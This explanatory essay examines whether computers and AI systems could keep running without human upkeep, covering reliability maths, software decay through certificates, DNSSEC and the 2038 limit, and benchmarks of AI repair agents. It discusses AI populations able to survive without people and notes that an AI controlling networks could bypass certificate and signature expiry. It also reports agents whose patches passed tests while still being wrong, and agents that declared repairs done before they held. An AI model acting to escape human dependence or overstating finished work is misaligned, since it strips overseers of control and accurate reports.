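# Could software and hardware sustain themselves without human maintenance?

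## What would it mean for a machine to sustain itself?

Computers keep working because people maintain them. Maintenance covers all the work that keeps a system doing its job: patching software, cleaning, repairing, replacing worn parts and supplying whatever the system uses up. A machine that sustained itself would do this work without people or direct other machines to do it. The idea is older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the mid-twentieth century. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, sketched a factory on the Moon that would build more factories like itself.

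Answering a single question typed into an AI chatbot requires a lot of equipment to work at the same time. The model, a very large file of numbers held in the memory of specialised chips, must be intact. Operating software loads that file, shares the chips among many users and keeps intruders out. The server around the chips needs reliable memory and steady power. Switches, routers and cables carry the question in and the answer out, cooling equipment removes the heat, and a power station supplies electricity to all of it through the grid. New chips are not needed during the few seconds an answer takes, but over years their supply matters as much as the rest, because chips fail and someone has to deliver replacements.

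Some upkeep happens before anything breaks. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023), a paper on robots for data centres, gives replacing backup batteries as an example of this preventive maintenance. It cites an estimate that doing such work regularly could prevent 30 to 40% of the timeouts caused by failing infrastructure hardware.

A machine can do its job automatically and still need people to maintain it. In laboratories that run biology experiments with robots, for example, people still refill the growth medium, check that items are in the right place, teach the robots their movements and fix whatever goes wrong, according to *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025). Similarly, an AI model can answer questions all day with nobody in the room, but it still depends on people for its upkeep.

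### Five abilities

"Self-sustaining" runs together at least five abilities, and a puncture is enough to tell most of them apart.

A fault-tolerant system keeps working after a part fails, usually because a spare is already in place, but it doesn't repair the part. For example, a lorry with paired rear wheels can keep driving with one flat tyre, but the tyre stays flat, and the next puncture on that side may stop the lorry.

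Repair restores a damaged part so that the same part can be used again, as when a cyclist patches a punctured inner tube. Self-repair is the stricter case in which a system restores its own damaged parts without outside help, as a finger does when a cut heals.

A driver who bolts on a wheel from the boot has swapped in a stored spare. This is often the easiest fix, since the driver doesn't need to know what went wrong with the old tyre or how to mend rubber, but each spare can be used only once.

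The ability to change a wheel does not help a machine make the spare tyre, which requires a factory with presses, rubber and a power supply.

Self-replication means building a complete working copy of a system, including its ability to copy itself. A strawberry plant does this when it sends out a runner that takes root and becomes a new plant, which can then send out its own runners. To check that a robot's copy could also replicate, NASA's team wanted a "Fertility Test", in which the first copy would have to build a second before the demonstration counted as a success.

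A machine can have one of these abilities without having the next. Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918, was very good at making parts, but it produced cars and tractors and never a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the complex took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines.

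Conversely, a machine that can copy itself may still be poor at repairing itself. Von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine that copies itself on a grid of simple cells, and proved that the design works. But a machine on that grid has no general way to read the condition of another machine it meets, and NASA's team observed that this severely limits its ability to repair others or itself.

The literature does not always distinguish between these. NASA's team defined "repair" broadly, to include mending, reconfiguring and replacing parts. That definition is reasonable for designing a factory, but it doesn't help someone asking where the replacement parts come from. Computer scientists have drawn one of the distinctions more carefully. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists fault tolerance and fault removal as separate means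 to a dependable system.

A single installation often has some of these abilities for some of its parts. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that in 2018, software at Facebook automatically fixed common faults in network devices and alerted a technician when it could not. The network could therefore repair some faults itself but needed technicians for others.

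### Measuring failure and repair

Reliability engineering supplies the numbers for all this. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's handbook, traces the field to nineteenth-century insurance, and the field still resembles actuarial work.

The failure rate is the rate at which the units still working fail at a given age. If 1,000 units are running at the start of a month and eight fail during it, the rate is about 0.8% a month. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time from one failure to the next. When the failure rate is constant, MTBF is one divided by that rate. For units that nobody repairs, engineers prefer the term "mean time to failure", which equals MTBF when the failure rate is constant. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to get a failed unit working again.

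Availability is the fraction of time, or of capacity, that is in working order. The usual formula is

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

and it shows that there are two ways to get a high figure: build things that seldom break, or fix them quickly. What goes into the repair time matters a great deal, however. Adams (2016), in *Availability*, a short NASA note, distinguishes inherent availability, which assumes ideal support and leaves out delays in logistics and administration, from operational availability, which counts them. A technician may need an hour to fit a part that took six weeks to arrive.

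The formula also takes for granted that repair happens at all. NIST draws a line between a repairable system and a non-repairable population, whose members "dwindle over time until all have eventually failed". For a population of that kind, with a constant failure rate, the share still working after time t is

exp(−t / MTBF)

Half the units have failed after 0.69 of the mean time between failures (MTBF), and about 37% still work after one full MTBF. This surprises people who read the MTBF as a typical lifespan.

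In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 machines, each with an MTBF of ten years, about 100 machines fail every year. (These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not measured failure rates for AI hardware.) If a technician repairs each one in two days, availability is 3,652 / 3,654, or 99.95%, so on an average day roughly one machine in 2,000 is out of service. Without repairs, the fraction of machines still working follows the survival formula.

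| Years elapsed | Working, with two-day repair | Working, with no repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 999 | 905 |
| 5 | about 999 | 607 |
| 10 | about 999 | 368 |
| 20 | about 999 | 135 |
| 30 | about 999 | 50 |
| 50 | about 999 | 7 |

The machines are identical in both columns, so repairs account for the whole difference. The middle column also assumes that parts keep arriving for fifty years. If waiting for parts lengthens each repair from two days to sixty, availability drops to 98.4% and about 16 machines are idle at any time, which most operators could tolerate. If parts stop arriving, the fleet declines as shown in the right-hand column. A store of 200 complete spare machines would delay that decline by about two years, provided a person or machine could install them.

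How serious the figures in the right-hand column are depends on what the machines are used for. If they answer separate queries, 607 machines can still do about 61% of the work. A job that fails if any of the 1,000 machines fails is far more fragile. NIST's rule for independent components is to multiply their survival probabilities. By that rule, such a job would run for less than four days on average before its first failure, even if every machine were new.

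The survival formula is inaccurate at both ends of a product's life. NIST reports that the failure rate for a wide range of components follows a bathtub-shaped curve when plotted against age. It starts high and falls for some weeks or months as defective units drop out, stays roughly flat for most of the useful life, and climbs again as materials wear out. NIST's *Exponential*, the handbook's page on the constant-rate model, recommends the model for the flat stretch, where early failures and wear are not a concern. A new installation will therefore lose more machines in its first months than the formula predicts, and an old one will lose them at an increasing rate.

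Ignoring wear is the more serious error when estimating how long abandoned hardware would last. NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps whose failure rate rises with use, so that about 30% fail within five years of ordinary driving. Assuming a constant failure rate with the same average life overestimates failures over five years, at about 43%. Over twenty years it underestimates them, with 11% of the pumps still working instead of the 6% predicted by the wear-out curve. Similarly, an MTBF of 500,000 hours, or 57 years, describes how rarely units fail during their normal service life, before wear sets in. It does not predict that any unit will run for 57 years, and wear may cause all of them to fail decades earlier. ReliaSoft's *Limitations of the exponential distribution for reliability analysis* notes that the mean alone is often a poor guide when the failure rate isn't constant.

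The arithmetic also assumes that machines fail independently of one another. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for computing in space, applies this assumption to repair robots. If each of four robots is in working order 95% of the time, and any two are enough for critical repairs, the chance that at least two are working is 99.95%. The study calls this result optimistic, because the robots share software, rails, tool storage and power, and one fault in any of these could disable all four. It recommends robots of differing design, and passive rails, winches and tow points that still work without power. I expect the same caution applies on the ground, where a bad software update can reach every machine in a fleet.

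### Lasting, lasting indefinitely, and growing

Spares run out, so a system's ability to sustain itself depends on how much it can make. Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a system can produce itself, measured by mass or by number of part types. At full closure, the system needs nothing from another factory, although Freitas and Merkle point out that it still takes in raw matter and energy from its surroundings.

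Measuring closure by mass can make a design look more self-sufficient than it is. Suppose the invented fleet could make every component of a replacement machine except one small controller chip, and had 500 of those chips in stock. Its closure by mass might be above 99%, but at 100 failures a year the chips would run out after five years and the fleet would start to shrink. NASA's team called such light but hard-to-make items "vitamin parts" and included microelectronics among them. The team also asked whether a system could supply its own control, which it called information closure. A lunar factory that takes instructions from supervisors on Earth is not independent, even if it produces all its own materials.

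A claim of self-replication also means less when more of the machine comes ready-made. The NASA study describes a hypothetical row of robots, each complete except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, the neighbour starts up, and in a sense the first robot has reproduced. But somebody else did nearly all the work by building the robots. Making the same copy from metal bars would be much harder, and making it from ore would be harder still.

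*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets the most demanding standard for AI that sustains itself. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power and robots, that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Only what is already built and in use counts, so an AI that could run power stations through robots does not qualify while people still run the stations.

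Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed the milestone as a more concrete forecasting target than "artificial general intelligence". Informed guesses at the milestone's date differ by decades. Cotra accepts that weaker versions of it may matter more for policy. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss one such version in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* They ask how many people a given population of AI systems would still need, and whether those people would need any expertise or could simply follow instructions through an earpiece.

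Her definition contains more than one requirement. One is running for a long time, which needs only durable parts, fault tolerance and a good stock of spares. A system could do this without any closure, and how long it ran would depend on how many spares it had and how well they kept.

Running indefinitely is a different problem, because any finite stock of parts runs out. The system needs a continuing supply of every part that wears out, including parts for the robots that install replacements and the machines that make them. It does not strictly need to copy itself as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 machines could stay that size by replacing each one that failed, for as long as materials and energy lasted.

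A fleet grows only if new machines are built faster than existing ones fail. In the invented fleet, 100 new machines a year for every 1,000 in service would keep the number steady. At 80 new machines, the fleet would shrink by 2% a year and halve in about 35 years, slowly enough to look stable for some time. At 150, it would grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years.

An AI population can also grow for a while without being able to sustain itself. Cotra notes that AI systems might begin by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. The number of copies would rise while the hardware kept ageing. Once those efficiency gains ran out, further growth would require mining quartz, making wafers, etching chips and building power plants. Even then, exponential growth could not continue indefinitely in a finite environment, as NASA's team acknowledged about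 its imagined lunar factory, which doubled every year.

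## Why does software stop working when nobody tends it?

A program is a sequence of instructions, so it doesn't break or wear out the way machine parts do. An exact copy of a program from 1990 will do in 2050 what it did in 1990 if it runs on the same machine with the same inputs. Yet neglected websites go down and old scripts fail to start, even though nobody has changed their code.

Untended software usually fails for one of four reasons: its surroundings change, errors pile up while it runs, an expiry date passes, or a newly discovered security hole goes unfixed.

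### Changing surroundings

In version 2 of the programming language Python, a programmer could display a word by typing "print" and then the word in quotation marks. Version 3 also requires brackets around the quoted word. A script from 2005 with one line in the old form will not start on a machine that has only version 3, even though the file has not changed. Online services that depend on each other have the same problem. If a payment company stops accepting the message format that a web shop uses, the shop can no longer take payments.

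Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) that a program in use must keep changing or become progressively less useful if it reflects some part of the real world. He exempted programs that a specification defines completely, such as one that finds the lowest common multiple of two numbers. Lehman's law is mostly about usefulness, and a program can lose much of that while still running. For example, if tax rates change and a payroll program doesn't, it will run without errors but pay everybody the wrong amount.

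David Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that software ages for two reasons. Owners fail to update it as needs change, and programmers who don't understand its design make updates that leave it harder to change each time. The second cause doesn't apply to software that nobody updates.

Several teams have measured how often old scientific code still runs. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Ana Trisovic and colleagues ran more than 9,000 files written in the statistical language R, which researchers had deposited with over 2,000 datasets in Harvard's Dataverse archive. When each file was run in a fresh installation of R, 74% stopped with an error. After the team automatically corrected common problems, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still failed.

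Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, do worse. João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues tried to run 863,878 of them from the code-sharing site GitHub for *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019). About 24% finished without an error, and 4% gave the same results as the stored ones. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024), Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen tested notebooks from biomedical papers. Of the 15,817 Python notebooks that came with a list of required libraries, 10,388 had lists that could still be installed in full. Only 1,203 of those ran to the end, and 879 matched the original results.

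These figures overstate decay, because much of this code would have failed on someone else's computer the day its author published it, for example because a data file was missing. None of the teams had test results from the time of publication, so their failure rates are better read as upper limits on decay. Samuel and Mietchen's installation step comes closer to measuring the effect of changes in the software a notebook depends on. About a third of the notebooks failed at this step, though some of the library lists were probably wrong from the start.

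### Errors that build up while a program runs

Some programs fail only because they have been running for a long time. A program should release memory when it has finished using it. If a mistake in the code makes it keep a little each time, called a memory leak, free memory shrinks until the program slows down or crashes. A leak of 2 megabytes an hour would use up 8 gigabytes of free memory in about five and a half months (invented figures). A week-long test would be unlikely to reveal it.

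In *Software Rejuvenation* (1995), Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T proposed preventing software failures by stopping the program at a convenient time, clearing its internal state and starting it again. In their mathematical model, a program drifts from a healthy state into a failure-prone one, then either crashes or undergoes a planned restart. Under this model, if a planned restart costs sufficiently less than a crash, the operator should restart the program as soon as it becomes failure-prone, and otherwise should never schedule a restart.

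Computers can restart failed software without human help. Many embedded devices contain a watchdog timer, a circuit that reboots the device if the software stops sending it a regular signal, and servers routinely restart crashed programs. But a restart clears only working memory. If a program has filled the disk with log files, the disk will still be full unless someone has set the system to delete old logs.

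### Dates that pass

Unlike the other causes, expiry is often deliberate. The most common example on the web is the certificate, a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Once a certificate expires, browsers show visitors a warning page, and most other programs refuse to connect.

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts that lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. According to *Shorter certificates are coming*, by the security researcher Helme, the maximum falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Twenty-five issuers voted for the change, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour.

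The argument for short lifetimes is that a certificate records what an issuer checked on a particular day, and the older that check is, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or somebody has stolen the key. Issuers can cancel a certificate early, but the CA/Browser Forum considers cancellation unreliable, whereas browsers reliably enforce expiry dates. By 2029 an issuer will also have to recheck who controls a domain if its last check is more than ten days old.

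An operator who renews by hand will then have about eight renewals a year instead of one. Many operators already use software to renew their certificates. A program on the server requests a new certificate, and the issuer replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file on the site. Once the program has done this, the issuer checks the file and sends the certificate. Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, provides 90-day certificates by default and six-day ones as an option, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026). It will shorten the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, but according to heise online's *Web PKI*, most administrators will notice little because their renewals are automatic.

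An unattended site can renew its certificate automatically for years, but only while the issuer exists, the domain still points to the server, and the renewal program still works with the issuer's system. With shorter certificate lifetimes, a fault in any of these takes the site down sooner.

Other renewals require people to meet in person. The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory, which turns names into numeric addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to prevent forged entries. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for other computers, can check these signatures through a chain that starts with a single master key for the root zone, the top of the directory.

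ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, holds the master key and uses it to sign working keys, which the company Verisign replaces every three months. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by the Verisign engineer Duane Wessels, describes the process. A month or two before the signing ceremony, Verisign sends a file with the next quarter's keys. At the ceremony, staff take the device that holds the master key out of a safe in a locked room and start a laptop from a DVD. Outside volunteers unlock the device with smartcards. A Verisign representative reads out a list of code words derived from the file, and the others compare them with the words on the screen to check that nobody has swapped the file. The administrator then tells the program to sign the keys.

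IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) governs the part of ICANN that runs these ceremonies. It requires three of seven designated outsiders to attend and to stay for as long as the device is active. IANA publishes the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so security evidently depends on the cards, the safes and the people. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or be set to expire more than 180 days in the future.

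IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) records the latest signing, on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, which covered the first quarter of 2027. If these signatures follow the usual pattern, the last will expire around 12 April 2027. Without another ceremony, resolvers that check signatures would then reject every name on the internet, even those whose owners never adopted DNSSEC, because verification starts at the root. Resolvers that don't check would keep working. An exception that IANA added in April 2020 allows people to prepare signatures further ahead after a disaster, but somebody still has to make them.

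Replacing the master key requires less work from the people who run resolvers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that it has happened twice, in 2018 and on 11 October 2026. A resolver that updates automatically begins to trust a new key after receiving it, signed by the old key, for 30 days. ICANN reported in July 2026 that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had accepted the new key. Neglected resolvers may be less likely to send data, so the true share could be lower. Still, the 2018 change went smoothly, and ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) mentions only a handful of resolvers that had trouble.

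The 2038 clock limit has no renewal procedure. Many older systems store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a signed 32-bit number. The largest value such a number can hold is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647

and the count gets there at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it wraps round to a negative number, which the system reads as a date in December 1901. A machine with that clock would then reject current web certificates as not yet valid. Newer systems use 64 bits, enough for about 292 billion years. Fixing an old one means rebuilding its programs and converting any stored data that leaves only 32 bits for a date. Some programs will fail before 2038, because they work with future dates. A 15-year loan agreed in 2026, for example, already runs past the limit.

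### Holes that stay open

Most security holes are in the code from the day it is written, but they do no harm until somebody finds them. On 21 October 2026 the team behind PHP, a programming language used to build a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let attackers take over servers. *The Internet Brief #1*, João's analysis for the network-data company IPinfo, reports that the official updates cover versions 8.2 to 8.5. People running the three versions before those can get patches if they build PHP themselves, but there are no patches for anything older.

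A week earlier, an IPinfo scan had found at least 620,000 addresses reporting a version too old for an official fix, nearly half of those that reported a version. João cautions that attackers may not be able to break into all of them, since some Linux distributors write their own fixes for old versions. For servers without any fix, however, the release made things worse, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is.

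Attackers can also misuse software without a flaw of this kind. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers forced refrigeration units at hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost, which is a normal function of the units. Five days earlier, IPinfo had counted 2,528 control panels for Danfoss refrigeration systems open to the internet, 1,331 of them in France. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher cited by Hackaday, thinks the attackers may not have needed a conventional vulnerability, because many units accept the username "admin" with a password that changes daily. Nobody has confirmed how they got in.

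### A web service abandoned today

Suppose the owner of a small online shop abandons it on 15 November 2026. The shop runs on a rented server, uses PHP 8.2 and renews its 90-day certificate automatically. The owner has just paid for another year of the domain name. Suppose also, optimistically, that the power stays on and the hardware keeps working. The outcome depends on whether only this owner has left or everyone who maintains the internet has stopped work too.

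| Time since abandonment | Only the shop is abandoned | Everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Nothing lapses. Attackers' programs go on probing the server for known holes. | Sites with six-day certificates begin to fail wherever automatic renewal breaks. |
| First quarter (to mid-February 2027) | Official fixes for PHP 8.2 end on 31 December. The current certificate would lapse by 13 February, but the software renews it first. | No new fixes appear for any version. Certificates renew only where the issuer's systems still run unattended. |
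| First year (to November 2027) | The domain registration lapses unless a stored payment card still works. The shop can then no longer prove control of its name, so certificate renewal fails too. | Root signatures run out around 12 April, and resolvers that check them reject every name. |
| First decade (to November 2036) | Every PHP version now on sale to hosts has lost official support, and the payment company has probably changed its message format. The 2038 limit is 14 months away. | The surroundings stop changing, so old formats remain valid. Expired certificates and root signatures still block most ordinary use. |

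A shop whose owner installed certificates by hand would do worse. Even a certificate issued on the day of departure, with the current maximum lifetime of 200 days, would expire on 3 June 2027. The shop might also go offline earlier if its hosting bill went unpaid, since the hosting company would eventually switch off the server.

Security holes are hard to place in a table like this because they have no due date. An intruder might take over the server in the first week, through a hole that was already public, or only after years. The intruder may also leave the shop running while using the server for something else, so a site that still loads may be compromised.

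The April date in the right-hand column is a deadline for the whole internet only as long as nobody changes the settings. Whoever controls a resolver can turn signature checking off, and whoever controls both ends of a connection can issue private certificates that last a century. An AI system with that control could do the same, though it would lose some protection against forgery. Certificate and signature expiry would therefore stop software that no human or machine is tending, but it doesn't physically limit software that can reconfigure its own network.

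### Software that nobody connects

Machines that aren't connected to a network avoid most of these problems. The controller in a washing machine or an old lift runs the same program on the same chip for decades. It has no certificates to renew and doesn't rely on a remote service, and an attacker would need physical access to it.

Old code can last in the same way if somebody preserves its surroundings. In 2020 the computer scientist Nicolas Rougier reran a program for the Apple II home computer that he had published in a magazine in 1988. An emulator, which is software that imitates the old machine, can run such programs without the original hardware. The scientific notebooks, whose surroundings nobody had deliberately preserved, mostly failed under much milder conditions.

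A frozen AI model on an offline machine could also last a long time, because the model and the software that runs it can stay unchanged. As long as the hardware works and no licence check needs the network, the model should answer questions about as well in ten years as it does now. It will have no information about the intervening decade, so it will become less useful in the way Lehman described, but a model that controls a pump or translates old letters may lose very little.

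Software can fail even when it is isolated from networks. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to cycle the power on Boeing 787s at regular intervals as an interim fix, after tests showed that the aircraft's generator control units would shut down after 248 days of continuous power. A signed 32-bit counter overflows after the same period if it counts hundredths of a second. The fault did not involve a network. Memory leaks and the 2038 limit can also affect offline machines.

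No study has divided software failures between those that start inside the machine and those that come from outside, so any estimate of the split is a judgement. In the shop's case, every lapse in the table came from outside, through rules, formats, payments or attackers. Software also produces faults by itself, but scheduled restarts can fix many of them, and a programmer can permanently remove the clock limit. Most of the decay therefore seems to come from the software's connections to things that change.

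Freezing the software works only while the hardware stays the same. When a chip fails and the only available replacement is a newer model, the old operating software may not support it. A person or program then has to adapt code that previously worked without attention.

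## Can AI agents maintain software without people?

Programmers routinely adapt old code to new environments, and AI agents now do a growing share of this work. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results until it judges a task finished. Agents can diagnose and fix many individual faults without supervision. There is much less evidence that they can keep a system working for months. Small mistakes accumulate, and automatic checks miss many of them.

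### From control loops to agents

In 2001 IBM called for "autonomic computing", meaning systems that would manage themselves much as the human nervous system regulates the heartbeat. The usual design repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. For example, a program might measure free disk space, predict that the disk will be full by Friday, select old logs to delete and delete them.

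Large AI installations still work this way. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with four layers. Chips and power supplies produce signals such as temperatures and error codes. Firmware, the software built into the hardware, reads these signals, and management software uses them to diagnose the fault. A scheduler then takes the affected server out of service or returns it to work.

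A loop like this can only choose among responses that engineers have prepared. Automated program repair changes the code itself. A typical early tool generated many small edits to a faulty program and kept one that passed the program's tests. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) traces fully autonomous patching to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2016. Systems such as Mayhem and Mechanical Phish found and patched flaws in compiled programs by themselves, but they relied on rigid, highly engineered procedures. A language model is more flexible because it can read an unfamiliar program and its error logs and propose a fix that nobody prepared.

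### One incident, from alert to release

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) recorded a complete repair by an agent. They ran a demonstration web shop of 11 small programs and broke it on purpose while simulated customers used it. Sixty-two minutes into one run, while four other faults were active, they gave the checkout program a bad version label, a common kind of faulty release.

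Alerts came from 44 rules for monitoring signals such as error rates. The researchers had written these rules beforehand, so people had already decided what counted as trouble. An agent named Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and then uses a language model, traced the relevant ones to the checkout program and its version label. At minute 65 it rolled the program back. It didn't need permission, because the researchers had chosen in advance which actions agents could take, and separate software blocked the rest. The shop's health check recovered by minute 70 and was still passing at minute 72, when the fault was due to end anyway.

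A rollback is a good response to a bad release, but it doesn't fix the code. If the shop needed something in the new version, somebody still has to write a version that works.

The developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, have automated much of that work too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a fuzzer that runs day and night, feeding unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. When the fuzzer finds a bug, it sends it to Anthropic's model Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix. People review the fix before it enters the main code. By July 2026, the fuzzer had run these parts of Bun 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

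In these two examples, people decide beforehand which alerts and actions to allow. When the code changes, they also decide whether to release the change.

### Patching security flaws unattended

The largest competition in unattended repair so far is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch security flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scored programs contained 63 known flaws, most of them planted by the organisers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The teams could not touch their systems after deployment, so a single failure could stop a system (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

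For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler agents on the same 63 flaws under laboratory conditions, and together these agents fixed 36. The seven competition systems together fixed 43, but missed nine that the simpler agents fixed. The competition systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in the real programs and patched 12 of them.

The scores depended more on staying in operation than on skill at patching. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. The second- and third-placed systems did well early but then stalled, probably because the compiled files for the network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system stopped working when its master scheduler ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied the standard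 techniques would have finished in the top three.

After the contest, the teams published the code for their repair systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on competition cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. The researchers had to build a new framework and move the winning system onto it. The tools had failed, like much other neglected software, because their surroundings changed.

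The contest also showed that a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Experts reviewed the simpler agents' patches that had passed every automatic check, and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should never have run forever. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges, which no test checked. The two top-placed competition systems did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. Accepting every patch that passed would therefore introduce new faults as well as fix old ones.

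### Upkeep over many changes

A patch contest tests each repair separately. In a program that people use for years, every change builds on earlier ones, and a shortcut that passes the current tests can make later changes harder. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) argues that tests of isolated tasks miss this damage.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well AI agents maintain software in *SWE-CI*, using 100 tasks from real Python projects. Each task starts with an old version of a project and has a later version as its target, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes ahead. One agent checks which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

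Most of the 20 models tested broke previously working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, completed more than half of the tasks without doing so. For 12 of the models, breakages became more frequent in later rounds, though each breakage tended to affect fewer tests.

These models date from early 2026 or before, and each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones, so current models would probably do better. But real maintenance is harder in one respect, because maintainers often have to work out what the program should become, whereas the agents can learn this from the later version's tests.

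Simple arithmetic shows why long stretches are so demanding. If each change has probability p of breaking something that nobody notices, and the changes are independent, the chance of getting through n changes without a hidden break is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a hypothetical 1% risk per change, the chance of surviving 71 changes is 49%. Raising that chance to 95% would require cutting the risk to about 0.07%, or one bad change in roughly 1,400. A programmer who is right 99% of the time is very useful to an employer who checks the work, but without checks would more likely than not leave a hidden fault within those 71 changes.

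### Keeping a live service running

Much maintenance happens under time pressure on systems that people are using. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on 20 incidents, each in a working copy of a business application with simulated traffic. Agents had an hour to resolve each incident. An attempt passed only if the service recovered and stayed healthy under fresh traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent made only permitted changes.

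The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its attempts. Averaged over all its settings, Astra passed 59%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. Agents often found the fault easily, and the typical agent took its first correct action after 3.3 minutes. But agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, and only 59% of those passed.

Many of the rest failed because the agent applied the right fix but stopped before a backlog had cleared or before records damaged by the fault had been repaired. Other agents applied a correct fix and then spoiled it with a further change. In 782 of the experiment's roughly 1,900 failures, the repair would have passed a check when the agent declared the job done, but it didn't survive a restart or the next trigger.

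Letting the models reason for longer helped little. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cost per incident more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues did not give the same incidents to human engineers, so 64.3% can't be compared directly with a professional's record. But they cite a separate database test, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

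In *SRE-Marathon*, the study with the broken checkout program, agents had to run a service continuously. About 60 faults occurred within an hour, with about six active at a time on average, and agents had to notice them from alerts. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, earning most of its points for grouping alerts and locating faults. No method in the main runs repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second overall and was best at repair.

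That result should be read with some caution because Tian and colleagues used cheaper models and spent less than $8 on each run. They removed each fault after only four to twelve minutes, so a correct repair could easily come too late. They also chose a far higher rate of faults than a normal service would have. Stronger agents successfully dealt with up to 78.5% of incidents on SREGym, a benchmark that presents them one at a time. The difference between the two results reflects the models and time limits as well as the continuous work in *SRE-Marathon*. Still, one of the agents in *SRE-Marathon* handled about 17% of faults from start to finish when a run contained five, 7% when it contained ten and none in the full runs, which suggests that overlapping faults are a large part of the difficulty.

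### Who tests the repair system?

Automatic repair can cause failures. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a review of hundreds of cloud outages, which found that automated responses caused about 30% of the failures that spread from one part of a system to another. Individually correct repairs can also conflict. Management software may begin fixing one fault on a server while the scheduler independently starts an incompatible fix for another fault.

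Kulkarni and colleagues studied 72,550 repair tickets from four years of operating one AI platform. In 49% of them, the fault crossed between layers, for example from a chip to the firmware that reports on it. Tickets involving all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for tickets involving only one. The tests that engineers ran before introducing new machines covered only 20 to 25% of the routes by which faults could spread.

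Their remedy is a program that keeps a map of these routes and repeatedly picks the next test to cover untried ones. It covered every route on the map within 9 to 12 rounds on three generations of machine, but most of this coverage was calculated from past tickets and design documents. The team physically tested four routes on the newest machine, and faults spread along all four, exposing weaknesses such as gaps in monitoring. The map also leaves out kinds of failure that have never happened, and a system running for decades without people would probably encounter some of them.

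### How much supervision do agents need?

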